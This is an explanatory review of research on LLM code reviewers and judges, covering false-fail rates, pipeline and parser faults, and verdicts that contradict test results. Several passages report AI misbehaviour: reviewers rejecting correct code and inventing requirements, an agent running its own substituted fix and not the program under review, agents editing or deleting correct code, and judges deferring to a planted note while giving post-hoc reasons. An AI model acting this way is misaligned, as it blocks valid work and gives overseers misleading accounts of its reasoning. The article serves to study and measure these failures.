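### Old bugs and broken environments

Nobody had told that reviewer the patch was bad. Guo and colleagues suspect that it confused the bug report's description of the old failure with the new test results.

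However, this is an interpretation of the model's answers. A direct test would be to rewrite the bug report in neutral language, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the verdict changes. The explanation also can't be complete. Bug reports normally describe a failure, yet Llama 3.1 8B accepted most correct patches when it had the official results, so something else must separate the patches it misjudged from the others.

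Another possible cause is a failure in the test environment, such as a missing program, even though it isn't evidence about the patch. While developing their review pipeline, Guo and colleagues found that an unrelated execution error led a reviewer to reject four out of five correct patches. The mistake is partly understandable, because an error message is also a tool result and in other cases does reveal a fault.

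An explicit warning may not stop a reviewer from going against the evidence. The notes on the PHP patch listed the agent's own tests as "failed", but included a warning that tests blocked by the environment were not by themselves a reason to reject. In the Astropy case, Qwen-2.5 72B still relied on the agent's blocked test run, although its instructions gave priority to the official results.

A cleaner prompt may not solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues removed the unchecked warnings, four of the six reviewers did better, but Qwen-2.5 72B rejected more correct patches. Stray signs of failure probably contribute to the errors, but they can't explain Qwen's result.

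### The right value in the wrong file

An agent can also have access to the right result but base its answer on something else. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. Their agents, which were not reviewers, answered 158 multiple-choice questions by writing and running simulations.

The simulator writes its results to a report that can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. In one condition, the report appeared in the agent's context, shortened if it was very long. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted. Agents could also have the simulator write a second file with quantities of their choice, which gave the same values as the report but with more digits.

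In one question, the report gave the correct option for a solution's pH, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 never opened the report. It read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

This was a common pattern. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 10%. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and establish three things about each run without asking a model to judge:

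1. whether the agent had computed the correct value
2. whether it had then seen that value
3. whether it had answered with it

GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about equally often with the report in view (65% of runs) and with the table of contents (62.5%). But among the runs in which it saw that value, it answered correctly in 95% with the report and 82% with the table of contents.

To confirm that the presentation caused the difference, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point in both conditions, so that both used the same simulation. Accuracy was 71% with the report in view and 62% with the table of contents.

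They also tested two remedies. Among runs that saw the right value, telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source raised the share of correct answers to about 99%. Telling them to round correctly left it at about 82%, and the agents kept cutting off digits. They only had to round because they had chosen the wrong file.

This is strong evidence about these agents and this task, but its relevance to code review is less certain. A reviewer might similarly write its own small script, rely on its output and never open the official test report. GPT-5.4 often skipped the report without losing accuracy overall, so the problem doesn't always show up in the final score.

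*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes a related problem in an actual reviewer. A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed 300 short programs and could run code. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program under review with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run of the fix doesn't show that the original was faulty. The agent rejected the program in all 171 of these reviews. Across all 300, it rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs.

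### When a passing result changes little

Some models may give test results little weight. In *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cited in the same replication, telling two model judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgments.

This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose reviewers mostly improved a great deal when they received official test results. The difference may come from what the judges were told. "All tests passed" could refer to old tests that didn't cover the bug, whereas Guo and colleagues stated separately that the fail-to-pass tests had passed and told some of their reviewers to treat that as decisive. A real effect can also be non-significant in a small sample. The finding is weak evidence that judges ignore tests, but it suggests that a bare statement of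 success may not change a verdict.

In a similar experiment, the replication showed six reviewers what each program returned for the examples in its written requirement, next to the expected values. This lowered the false-fail rate by only 1.5 points, to 14.4%, because it turned 96 false fails into correct passes but also turned 57 correct passes into false fails.

The reviewers may have had good reason not to be swayed by the examples, which cover only a few inputs. Of the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one reviewer had rejected, 77 turned out to be defective. In those cases, the reviewer may have found a fault that the examples miss.

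### Does the written reason show the cause?

Most of these explanations depend on what the model wrote about its own verdict, which is not a reliable account of the cause. Brown and colleagues can show this because they inserted the note themselves, so they know what changed between the two sets of reviews.

Sometimes the judge named the expert as its reason, and in other cases it gave a different one. One agent had to identify five musical instruments in a museum's collection and called an erhu, a Chinese fiddle, a "huqin", the name of the wider family. Without a note, the judge called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the work. With a note saying the work had failed, it found the same fact in the same sources, but called the name "factually incorrect" and failed the work. Anyone reading only the second explanation would think the name had decided the verdict. The case was close, since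 one of the three reviews without the note also failed the work. Brown and colleagues connect such cases with earlier research in which models' written reasoning justified a conclusion they had already reached.

The same doubt applies to the votes that Guo and colleagues printed, because their prompt asked for the decision first, then the reason, then the evidence. A language model produces its text in order, and Llama 3.1 8B has no separate stage for reasoning before it answers. The sentence "relevant tests failed" therefore came after the decision to reject and cannot have caused it. The instructions also listed failed tests as a ground for rejection, so a model that had already written "reject", for whatever reason, may have given that ground as its reason.

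If so, some of these cases of verdict misreading are not reading errors. But the model could also have misread the results before it wrote anything, and the printed votes would look the same. One way to tell the difference is to ask the model what the tests showed before asking for a verdict. If it reports a pass and still rejects the patch, it read the result correctly and went wrong in the decision.

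In many of the over-trust cases, the judge wrote down the correct finding before it gave its verdict, which rules out a reading error. These cases don't show why the judge gave the note more weight than its own finding. Brown and colleagues call this "motivated deference", which goes beyond what they measured.

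## How many apparent contradictions come from the software around the model?

The explanations so far assume that the model saw the evidence and that the pipeline stored the verdict it gave. Ordinary software prepares the reviewer's input, runs its process and extracts a verdict from its answer, and an error in any of these steps can make the model appear to contradict its tools. Nobody appears to have measured how many contradictions in code review arise this way, but several studies show how large the effect can be.

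### Extracting the verdict

A reviewer answers in text, but the pipeline needs a single value such as pass or fail, so a small program called a parser extracts one from the answer. Suppose a reviewer ends with "All 12 tests pass, so I see no reason to fail this patch". A parser that looks for "pass" or "fail" and takes the last match would record a fail.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured this kind of error in language models playing Texas Hold'em against each other. On each turn, the model reasoned in writing, stated its conclusion on a line beginning with "DECISION", and then gave its move in a structured format that the game software could execute. Wang counted how often the conclusion contradicted the move, using two different parsers to extract the conclusion. One searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last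 match. The other used only the decision line.

| Model | Mismatch, phrase search | Share parsed | Mismatch, decision line | Share parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |

The agents almost always made the move they had announced. The phrase search failed because an agent mentions several options in its reasoning and often doesn't choose the last one.

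Haiku's two rates are not perfectly comparable because they probably come from different runs. Their published intervals imply about 200 decisions for the phrase search and about 1,900 for the decision line. Flash-Lite's figures fit a single run of 441 decisions, and its rate also fell by 20 points. A decision line helps only if the model writes one. DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote one in only 62% of its answers, and 1.4% of those had a mismatch.

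A reported contradiction rate of 20% could therefore come almost entirely from parser errors. To interpret such a rate, readers need to know how the researchers extracted the verdicts and how many answers they could not parse.

Better extraction doesn't remove real contradictions. In a separate run, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify a call, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In 11% of decisions, its numbers were reasonable and its rule was correct, but its decision did not follow from them. In one case, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and restated a rule that required a raise above about 22%, then called instead of raising because the hand seemed marginal. This resembles a reviewer that correctly reads "12 passed" and fails the patch anyway. Of these errors, 99.5% were on the cautious side. In a further run, telling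 Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these errors from 13.9% to 6.8%.

### What happens when there is no clear verdict

Pipelines differ in how they treat an unclear answer. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models as judges, and its parser tries six patterns in turn to find the verdict. If the first five fail, it takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last. An answer such as "This looks correct, and I found nothing incorrect" would then count as "incorrect". *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts as invalid and never infers one from free text.

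The pipeline in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tries to recover a label by matching text. If the matching or the call to the judge fails, it records a failure with a score of zero. In code review, the same rule would turn a network error into a false fail.

When the prompt requires a verdict line, the choice of parser usually matters little. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) asked 68 models whether functions contained a security flaw. The functions came in pairs, one from before a security fix and one from after it, and a model earned credit only if it judged both correctly. Each answer had to begin with a verdict line. Cichoń and Dmitruk extracted the verdicts with a simple parser, then repeated the scoring with language models that read the whole answer.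 The median change in score was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For individual models, the score changed by between −0.11 and +0.17. The parser missed Ministral 3 8B's verdict on 14.1% of functions because the model often put it in bold type. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer, 19.3% of GPT-5.2's answers had no verdict line, but all of them had one when the limit was 32,768 tokens.

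Using a language model as the parser can create new errors. Grok 4.3 extracted a verdict of "not vulnerable" from all 86 empty outputs. In code review, the same error would record a pass when the reviewer had written nothing.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that about 24% of one judge's answers were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. It traced the difference to a bug in how the pipeline generated text. It recommends forcing the output into a fixed format, although this may change how a model reasons. Its pipeline stops a rerun if more than 1% of the verdicts are unreadable.

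### A missing file and a recorded pass

Shi and colleagues published a case in which the judge reached the right conclusion but the pipeline stored the opposite. An agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename it "answer.html". It read 51 files but renamed none of them. The judge searched for "answer.html", confirmed that it did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created the required file, but the recorded verdict was "PASS".

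Shi and colleagues suggest that the judge may have run out of tokens before it gave a final verdict, or that the parser may have used an earlier, incorrect output. Running out of tokens would not fully explain the pass, because the software would still have had to turn a missing verdict into a pass. They classify the case as a failure to call tools or a "system issue", but the judge had run the search it needed. At least one of the mistakes they attribute to judges is therefore probably a software error.

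### Evidence that never reached the reviewer

A reviewer may also respond sensibly to input that lacks the evidence. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a pipeline that converts records of agents' work into text for a judge model. The agents worked on function-calling and customer-service tasks, not code. When an agent calls a tool without writing a message, the call appears only in a separate field of the record. The conversion program, or renderer, copied the messages and the tool results but left out that field.

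Xia and colleagues selected two steps from each of 30 records, one that the benchmark labelled an error and one that it labelled correct. Of these 60 steps, 53 were blank when they reached the judge.

Five judges each assessed every step twice and could answer "wrong", "not wrong" or "unable to decide". A step counted as flagged only if the judge called it wrong both times. Xia and colleagues then restored the missing calls and compared the results. The table shows how many of the 30 steps were flagged when the text ended at the step being judged.

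| Judge | Error steps, calls missing | Error steps, calls restored | Correct steps, calls missing | Correct steps, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

With the calls missing, Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step, which made it seem to overlook almost every error. GPT-5.6 Luna instead flagged 23 of the 30 correct steps. That number fell to 7 when the calls were restored, so most of its false fails depended on a fault in the renderer. Luna also flagged 22 error steps without the calls, but this doesn't show that it could detect errors, since it flagged correct steps just as often.

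The omission also distorted the pipeline's main result. The pipeline tested whether judges flag more errors when they can see what happened after a step. With the calls missing, showing Opus 5 the later messages added 15 flags on error steps and 2 on correct steps, a difference of 13. With the calls restored, the difference was 2. The later messages had probably helped Opus 5 work out what the blank steps contained.

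The pipeline's own checks had all passed. They compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the software recorded its hash, but the text was already incomplete by then. Two other sets of checks, written separately from the same plan, also found nothing wrong. One of them hashed the same text twice and compared the results, which would always match.

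Xia and colleagues then planted 19 faults to see whether bad input would reach a stand-in for the judge. Stopping the pipeline after any failed check blocked 11 of them. Checking the files again just before use blocked another 4, and requiring every tool result to match a call blocked 3 more. The last fault was a leftover script that never ran. These numbers don't predict how well the same controls would work elsewhere, because Xia and colleagues knew the code when they designed the faults. They had also chosen this pipeline because they knew about the omission. Their simplest test should work elsewhere, though. It passes the renderer a message that contains only a tool call and checks that the call appears in the text.

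### When the tool result is misleading

Sometimes the reviewer receives the whole tool result, but part of it is wrong. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents bugs to fix in a project whose instruction file contained an outdated test command. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and returned an error code.

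The agents rarely saw that exit code, because they had sent pytest's output through `tail` or `head`, programs that keep only the last or first lines. In such a chain, the shell (the program that runs the commands) normally returns the exit code of the last program. `tail` had worked, so the shell reported success. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and the agent software, Claude Code, flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

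The agents fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, so the damage was mostly wasted work. But the same problem could make a reviewer seem to contradict a tool whose output it had read correctly. In Sonnet's runs, the command returned exit code 0 but printed a message that no tests had run. If a reviewer had rejected the fix for lack of test evidence, an automatic comparison with the exit code would have counted the rejection as a contradiction. The shell option `pipefail` preserves the error code, although it can also cause a false failure if `head` stops reading early.

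The software that interprets test results can also hide failures. One benchmark parser, for example, counts skipped tests as passes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that stored an exit code but never checked it. When the program under test crashed, it printed nothing. The test looked for unexpected items in the empty output, found none and passed.

### Failed reviews that count as complete

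The reviewer agent is a program with its own exit code, separate from the test runner's. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, studied software that asks one company's coding agent to review another's finished work. For a review to count, they required, among other things, that the reviewer receive the complete input, finish within a time limit and return a usable answer. They then simulated failures, using the output formats of two reviewers, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to see what the software would record.

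The input test delivered 1%, 50%, 99%, or all but the last character of a 300,000-character text, and the simulated reviewer then returned a verdict that looked normal. An earlier version of the software had counted all four cases as completed reviews. Another test cancelled the review while the software was cleaning up after the reviewer's process, and the software again counted the review as complete.

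A later check also found that the software accepted a well-formed verdict even when the reviewer ended with a nonzero exit code. Xu and Chen repaired all three faults. The table shows how to interpret the exit code and the output together.

| Reviewer's exit code | Output | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Well-formed verdict | The verdict, if the full input arrived |
| Zero | Empty or unreadable | No review |
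| Nonzero | Well-formed verdict | No review |
| Nonzero | Empty or unreadable | No review |

A process can exit with code zero, meaning it reported no error, and still have printed nothing. It can also return a well-formed verdict even though it failed before finishing its work. Even a zero exit code and a well-formed verdict together don't show that the review was complete, because a reviewer can produce both after reading only half a patch.

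Rejecting every nonzero exit will discard some good reviews, such as when a reviewer finishes its work and then crashes while shutting down. This is usually acceptable because the pipeline can run the review again.

Xu and Chen found the exit-code fault after collecting 25 observations for a study, with two more pending. They hadn't recorded the exit code of each attempt, so they couldn't tell whether the fault had affected any of the observations. They set all 27 aside and started over. Their simulations show how the software handles each failure, but not how often those failures happen in practice.

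### What to rule out before blaming the model

Some contradictions survive these checks. Llama 3.1 8B's five votes against the PHP patch are an example, since their stated reasons match the recorded verdict and some of them quote the test results. Most reported contradictions come with less detail. Before attributing one to the model, it makes sense to work backwards from the stored verdict:

1. **Compare the stored verdict with the reviewer's raw answer.** If the answer contains no verdict, or a different one, the fault lies in the recording.
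2. **Check that the review finished.** Look at the reviewer's exit code and at any timeout, cancellation or limit on the length of its answer.
3. **Read the exact text that the reviewer received.** It should contain the whole patch, the relevant tool calls and the complete test result. A matching hash does not show this.
4. **Check the test result itself.** Confirm that tests ran, that the exit code belongs to the test runner, and that the result applies to the patch under review.
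5. **Compare the reviewer's stated reason with that result.** If the reviewer received a clear and complete result and still misstated it, the error is the model's.

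## How often does automated review fail correct code?

In the studies below, automated reviewers failed correct code at rates from about 2% to about 92%, depending on the model, the prompt and how carefully the researchers checked that the code was correct. These rates count every cause, including errors that don't contradict a tool, such as inventing a requirement, misjudging an edge case or getting a rule of the programming language wrong. Most of the rates come from reviewers that only read the code and a description of what it should do.

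### Short programs and written requirements

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written requirement and a program that met it, and asked whether the program satisfied the requirement. The roughly 700 programs were the reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, two public benchmarks of short Python exercises, and QuixBugs, a small public benchmark of classic algorithms. When the models only had to answer yes or no, they rejected between 20% and 48% of these programs, depending on the model and benchmark.

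Jin and Chen then tested one prompt that asked for an explanation along with the verdict, and another that also asked for a corrected program. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false-fail rate rose from 48% with the verdict alone to 78% with the explanation and 89% with both additions. The other models' rates changed much less. Gemini's rose from 41% to 47% on the same programs, and on QuixBugs it started and ended at 27.5%.

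Every program in this first study was correct, so a reviewer that passed everything would have scored perfectly. In the extended study of March 2026, Jin and Chen paired each correct program with a buggy one. They also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. On average across models and benchmarks, the models failed 42% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 61% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs they passed fell from 11.5% to 7.9% with the longer prompt. For every 100 correct and 100 buggy programs, the models given the longer prompt caught about 4 more bugs and failed about 19 more correct programs.

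The averages have exceptions. Mistral rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain itself (31%, down from 36%), but more when it also had to supply a fix (49%). Rates can also vary widely between studies. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26% in the second, which used a different release of the benchmark.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false fails. Of these, 48% were claims of a general error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would go wrong. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13% were claims of a boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% came from misreading the description. Most of the objections were that the program would give wrong results, and complaints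 about style or speed were rare.

Some rejections didn't match their own explanations. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. In 93% of the 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, the model rejected the code but explained that it was fine. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in most of them it passed the code and then described a defect.

### What held after an audit of the labels

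The November 2026 replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reused the paired programs and the prompts with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It first examined the labels, which had serious problems. The published MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them, so any program that loaded would pass. The 533 MBPP entries contained only 91 distinct correct programs, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of their indentation, which the prompt tells reviewers to ignore. In 28 cases, fixing the indentation produced a program with no known fault.

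The replication relabelled the programs using the strongest public tests available and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, which gave 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. It then looked for counterexamples (inputs on which a supposedly correct program fails), mainly among the programs that reviewers had rejected, and found that 79 of the 424 were defective. The table gives the average false-fail rate under each set of labels.

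| Reviewers | Labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original models | As published | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models | As published | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models | Strongest public tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models | Corrected after counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

As in the original finding, all six newer models rejected more correct programs under the longer prompt. The relative increase also held, with rejection rates about 1.4 to 1.5 times the verdict-only rate in each of the first three rows.

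The rate at which automated review failed correct code fell from 42% to 15% in the replication. The first two rows use the same programs, labels and scoring, so the labels can't explain the drop. The models, sampling settings and system prompt all changed between the studies. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the replication can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

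The drop from 10.6% to 3.7% comes from the labels. Most of the verdicts that looked like false fails under the stronger tests were correct, because the program had a fault. The 3.7% is probably slightly too low, since programs that every reviewer accepted got less scrutiny and some of them may also be defective. The rate also depends on what counts as a fault. For 29 of the programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit, such as when an integer grows too large for Java to store. If a team counts these programs as correct, the two rates in the last row become 5.0% and 8.7%.

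Rejection rates also varied widely between models. With the longer prompt and the stronger-test labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27%. Two larger models rejected fewer correct programs than smaller models from the same companies. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

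With the corrected labels, showing reviewers the results of the requirement's examples gives a reduction of 0.4 points instead of the 1.5 mentioned earlier, and the interval includes zero. Claude Opus 5.5's rejection rate for correct programs was 2.4 points higher with the results than without them. A change of client software during the study may explain part of that increase. Among answers collected the same way, the increase was 1.3 points and not clearly different from zero.

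### What the extra false fails buy

Asking the reviewer for an explanation and a fix gives the coding agent more to work with. When the six newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 93% of the time, and two model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, then by the replication's estimate, asking for both adds about 2 false fails and yields about 9 working repairs. That is worthwhile if somebody uses the repairs, but a pipeline that stores only the verdict gets the extra false fails without the repairs.

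A false fail can do more damage when the reviewer also proposes a fix. Of the 121 fixes that reviewers proposed for programs with no known fault, 29% (interval 14% to 44%) failed the tests or did not run. A coding agent that applied those fixes would have replaced working code with broken code.

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that checks a reviewer's fail verdict by running the original program and the reviewer's fix on the same inputs. If the two behave identically, or only the fix fails, the filter changes the verdict to a pass. In their study, this cut the average false-fail rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%. In the replication, the filter reduced the rate on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% when the tests actually ran.

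Many of the remaining disagreements came from wrong labels. In 82 of the 195 supposed false fails, the program and the fix gave different outputs on at least one input. The written requirement supported the fix in 57 of these cases and the original program in 2. In the other 23, the requirement either did not determine which output was correct or did not allow the input.

### Hardware designs

The same lopsided errors appear in hardware code. Mahmud tested 12 models as reviewers on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in each pair share a specification, but only one passes a simulation. Code-writing models made the mistakes in 97 of the faulty modules, and engineers inserted faults by hand in the other 17. The reviewers saw one module at a time. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

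| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Across all 12 models, there were 325 false fails and 59 false passes. The typical causes resemble those that Jin and Chen found. Reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a value occupies, or invented requirements about timing and resets. They also objected to legal syntax from newer versions of the language.

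The rate at which a model rejects correct code on one task does not reliably predict its rate on another. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules here but 10.8% of correct programs in the replication, under the verdict-only prompt and the stronger-test labels. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of correct modules here but no correct patches when Guo and colleagues gave it the official test results.

To check the catches, Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each explanation with both modules and the failed simulation, without telling them which model had written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations the judges had marked as false technical claims and agreed with 48 of the labels. Overall, 94% of catches named the real defect, but the rate was lower for weaker reviewers. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but named the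 actual defect in only 41% of them.

In one case, a module had a faulty asynchronous reset, the signal that returns a circuit to its starting state regardless of the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they cited legal syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. A coding agent that followed either review would rewrite the harmless line and leave the fault in place.

### Why the order of the answer matters

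Asking for the reason before the verdict instead of after it improved accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points in the three models that Mahmud tested this way. Telling the models to trace the circuit step by step, but still give the verdict first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models failed fewer correct modules. GPT-4.1, for example, went from judging 70% of modules correctly to 86%.

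This is compatible with Jin and Chen's finding that asking for explanations made reviewers worse, because their longer prompts requested the explanation after the verdict, too late to inform it. The request itself could still affect the verdict, because a model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and a prompt that ends by asking for a fix may suggest that something needs fixing.

Two other prompts in the first study fit this explanation. Both made the model analyse the requirement and the code before it decided, and neither asked for a fix. They cut GPT-4o's false-fail rate on HumanEval from 48% to 28% with one and 15% with the other, but one of them raised the rate on MBPP. Jin and Chen also tested no buggy programs, so they couldn't tell whether the model was judging better or just passing more code. Mahmud's test included faulty modules, so it is the stronger evidence.

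Taking a majority vote over five answers did not improve accuracy for three commercial models. Accuracy changed by between −1.3 and 0 points, because all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

### Spurious comments on pull requests

An agent that reviews a pull request usually leaves a list of comments instead of one verdict. The equivalent of failing correct code is a spurious comment, which reports a problem that doesn't exist or doesn't matter. The rate of spurious comments isn't comparable with a false-fail rate, because the same review can report a real bug and include several spurious comments.

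*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of agent on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug into an open-source project. One agent read the change once. The other also read the change, then reread its own review and searched for bugs it had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each comment as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise (a wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comment). The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

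| Agent | Known bugs found | Share of comments that were noise | Noise comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 16% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 33% | 34% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 26% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 28% | 52% | 4.5 |

Searching again found more bugs, but it also doubled the share of noise. The published precision figures, between 3% and 5%, look far worse than the noise figures because a comment counts as correct only if it identifies the one known bug. The noise figures are also limited because they rely on a single model's classifications.

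In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code. On the open-source tasks, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, found 72% of the known bugs within its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, found 48%.

The study counts the agents' comments but doesn't check whether the ones unrelated to the known bug are right, so it gives no rate of spurious comments. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and Opus 4.6 a little over two. If only the top comment counts, Opus 5's lead shrinks from 24 points to 6. Some of the progress in finding bugs therefore comes from reporting more possible bugs, and it is unknown how many of the extra reports are false alarms. The agents could run code but did so in only 8% of their turns,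 so they too judged mostly by reading.

Evidence from everyday use is rougher. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) draws on 518,000 merged pull requests reviewed by bots and reports a precision of about 0.6. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful. Closed pull requests are not a typical sample, so that 60% figure may be lower elsewhere.

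*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had no faults, a case the two benchmarks of known bugs can't test. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the correct code in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When a rule-checking program reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a very small sample, and the word "fix" encourages edits, much as it does in Jin and Chen's longest prompt.

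### A study that found judges too lenient

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Consensus*. They had models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback written by six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found around 7.5% invalid.

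Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback, so their false-fail rate was below 4%. But they typically caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected the most valid feedback, about 16%. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 31%, while 95.5% of valid feedback still passed.

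The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because GPT-4o appears in both lines of research. It rejected at most 16% of the valid feedback, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, but 26% to 88% of the correct HumanEval and MBPP programs in Jin and Chen's second study. Several differences between the studies probably matter more:

- **The task.** Jin and Chen asked whether a program was correct. Jain and colleagues asked whether a criticism of a program was correct, and the judges could see that the program had failed its tests. Accepting the criticism meant agreeing that the code had a fault. Both results would follow if models too readily believe that code is faulty, though nobody has tested this directly.
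- **The prompt.** Jain and colleagues had the judge analyse each item before classifying it, which in Mahmud's experiment reduced false fails. Their prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and showed the judge a corrected program. Brown and colleagues found that judges often defer to a supposed expert, so the attribution may have made criticism harder to reject.
- **The labels.** The human experts counted optional improvements and redundant explanations as valid. A judge could therefore accept almost anything harmless and be right.
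- **The errors to catch.** Invalid feedback is fluent text by a capable model, while many of the buggy programs contain a small planted fault. Planted faults are easier to spot. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

Models can also be too lenient when they review code. In Jin and Chen's second study, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 57% of the correct HumanEval programs even with the shortest prompt. Yet the same model was the one that accepted all nine incomplete patches when Guo and colleagues showed it only the issue and the patch. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a browser-automation tool, in which every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the code as doing something it did not do. Whether a model is too strict or too lenient evidently depends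 on what it reads and what the prompt asks for, so it makes little sense to correct for a general bias in either direction without measuring it on the specific task.

### How many fail verdicts are wrong?

How often a fail verdict is wrong depends on how much of the incoming code is correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches are correct and the reviewer catches 90% of the 200 defective ones.

| False-fail rate | Correct patches failed | Defective patches caught | Share of fail verdicts that are wrong |
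|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 180 | 240 of 420 (57%) |
| 5% | 40 | 180 | 40 of 220 (18%) |

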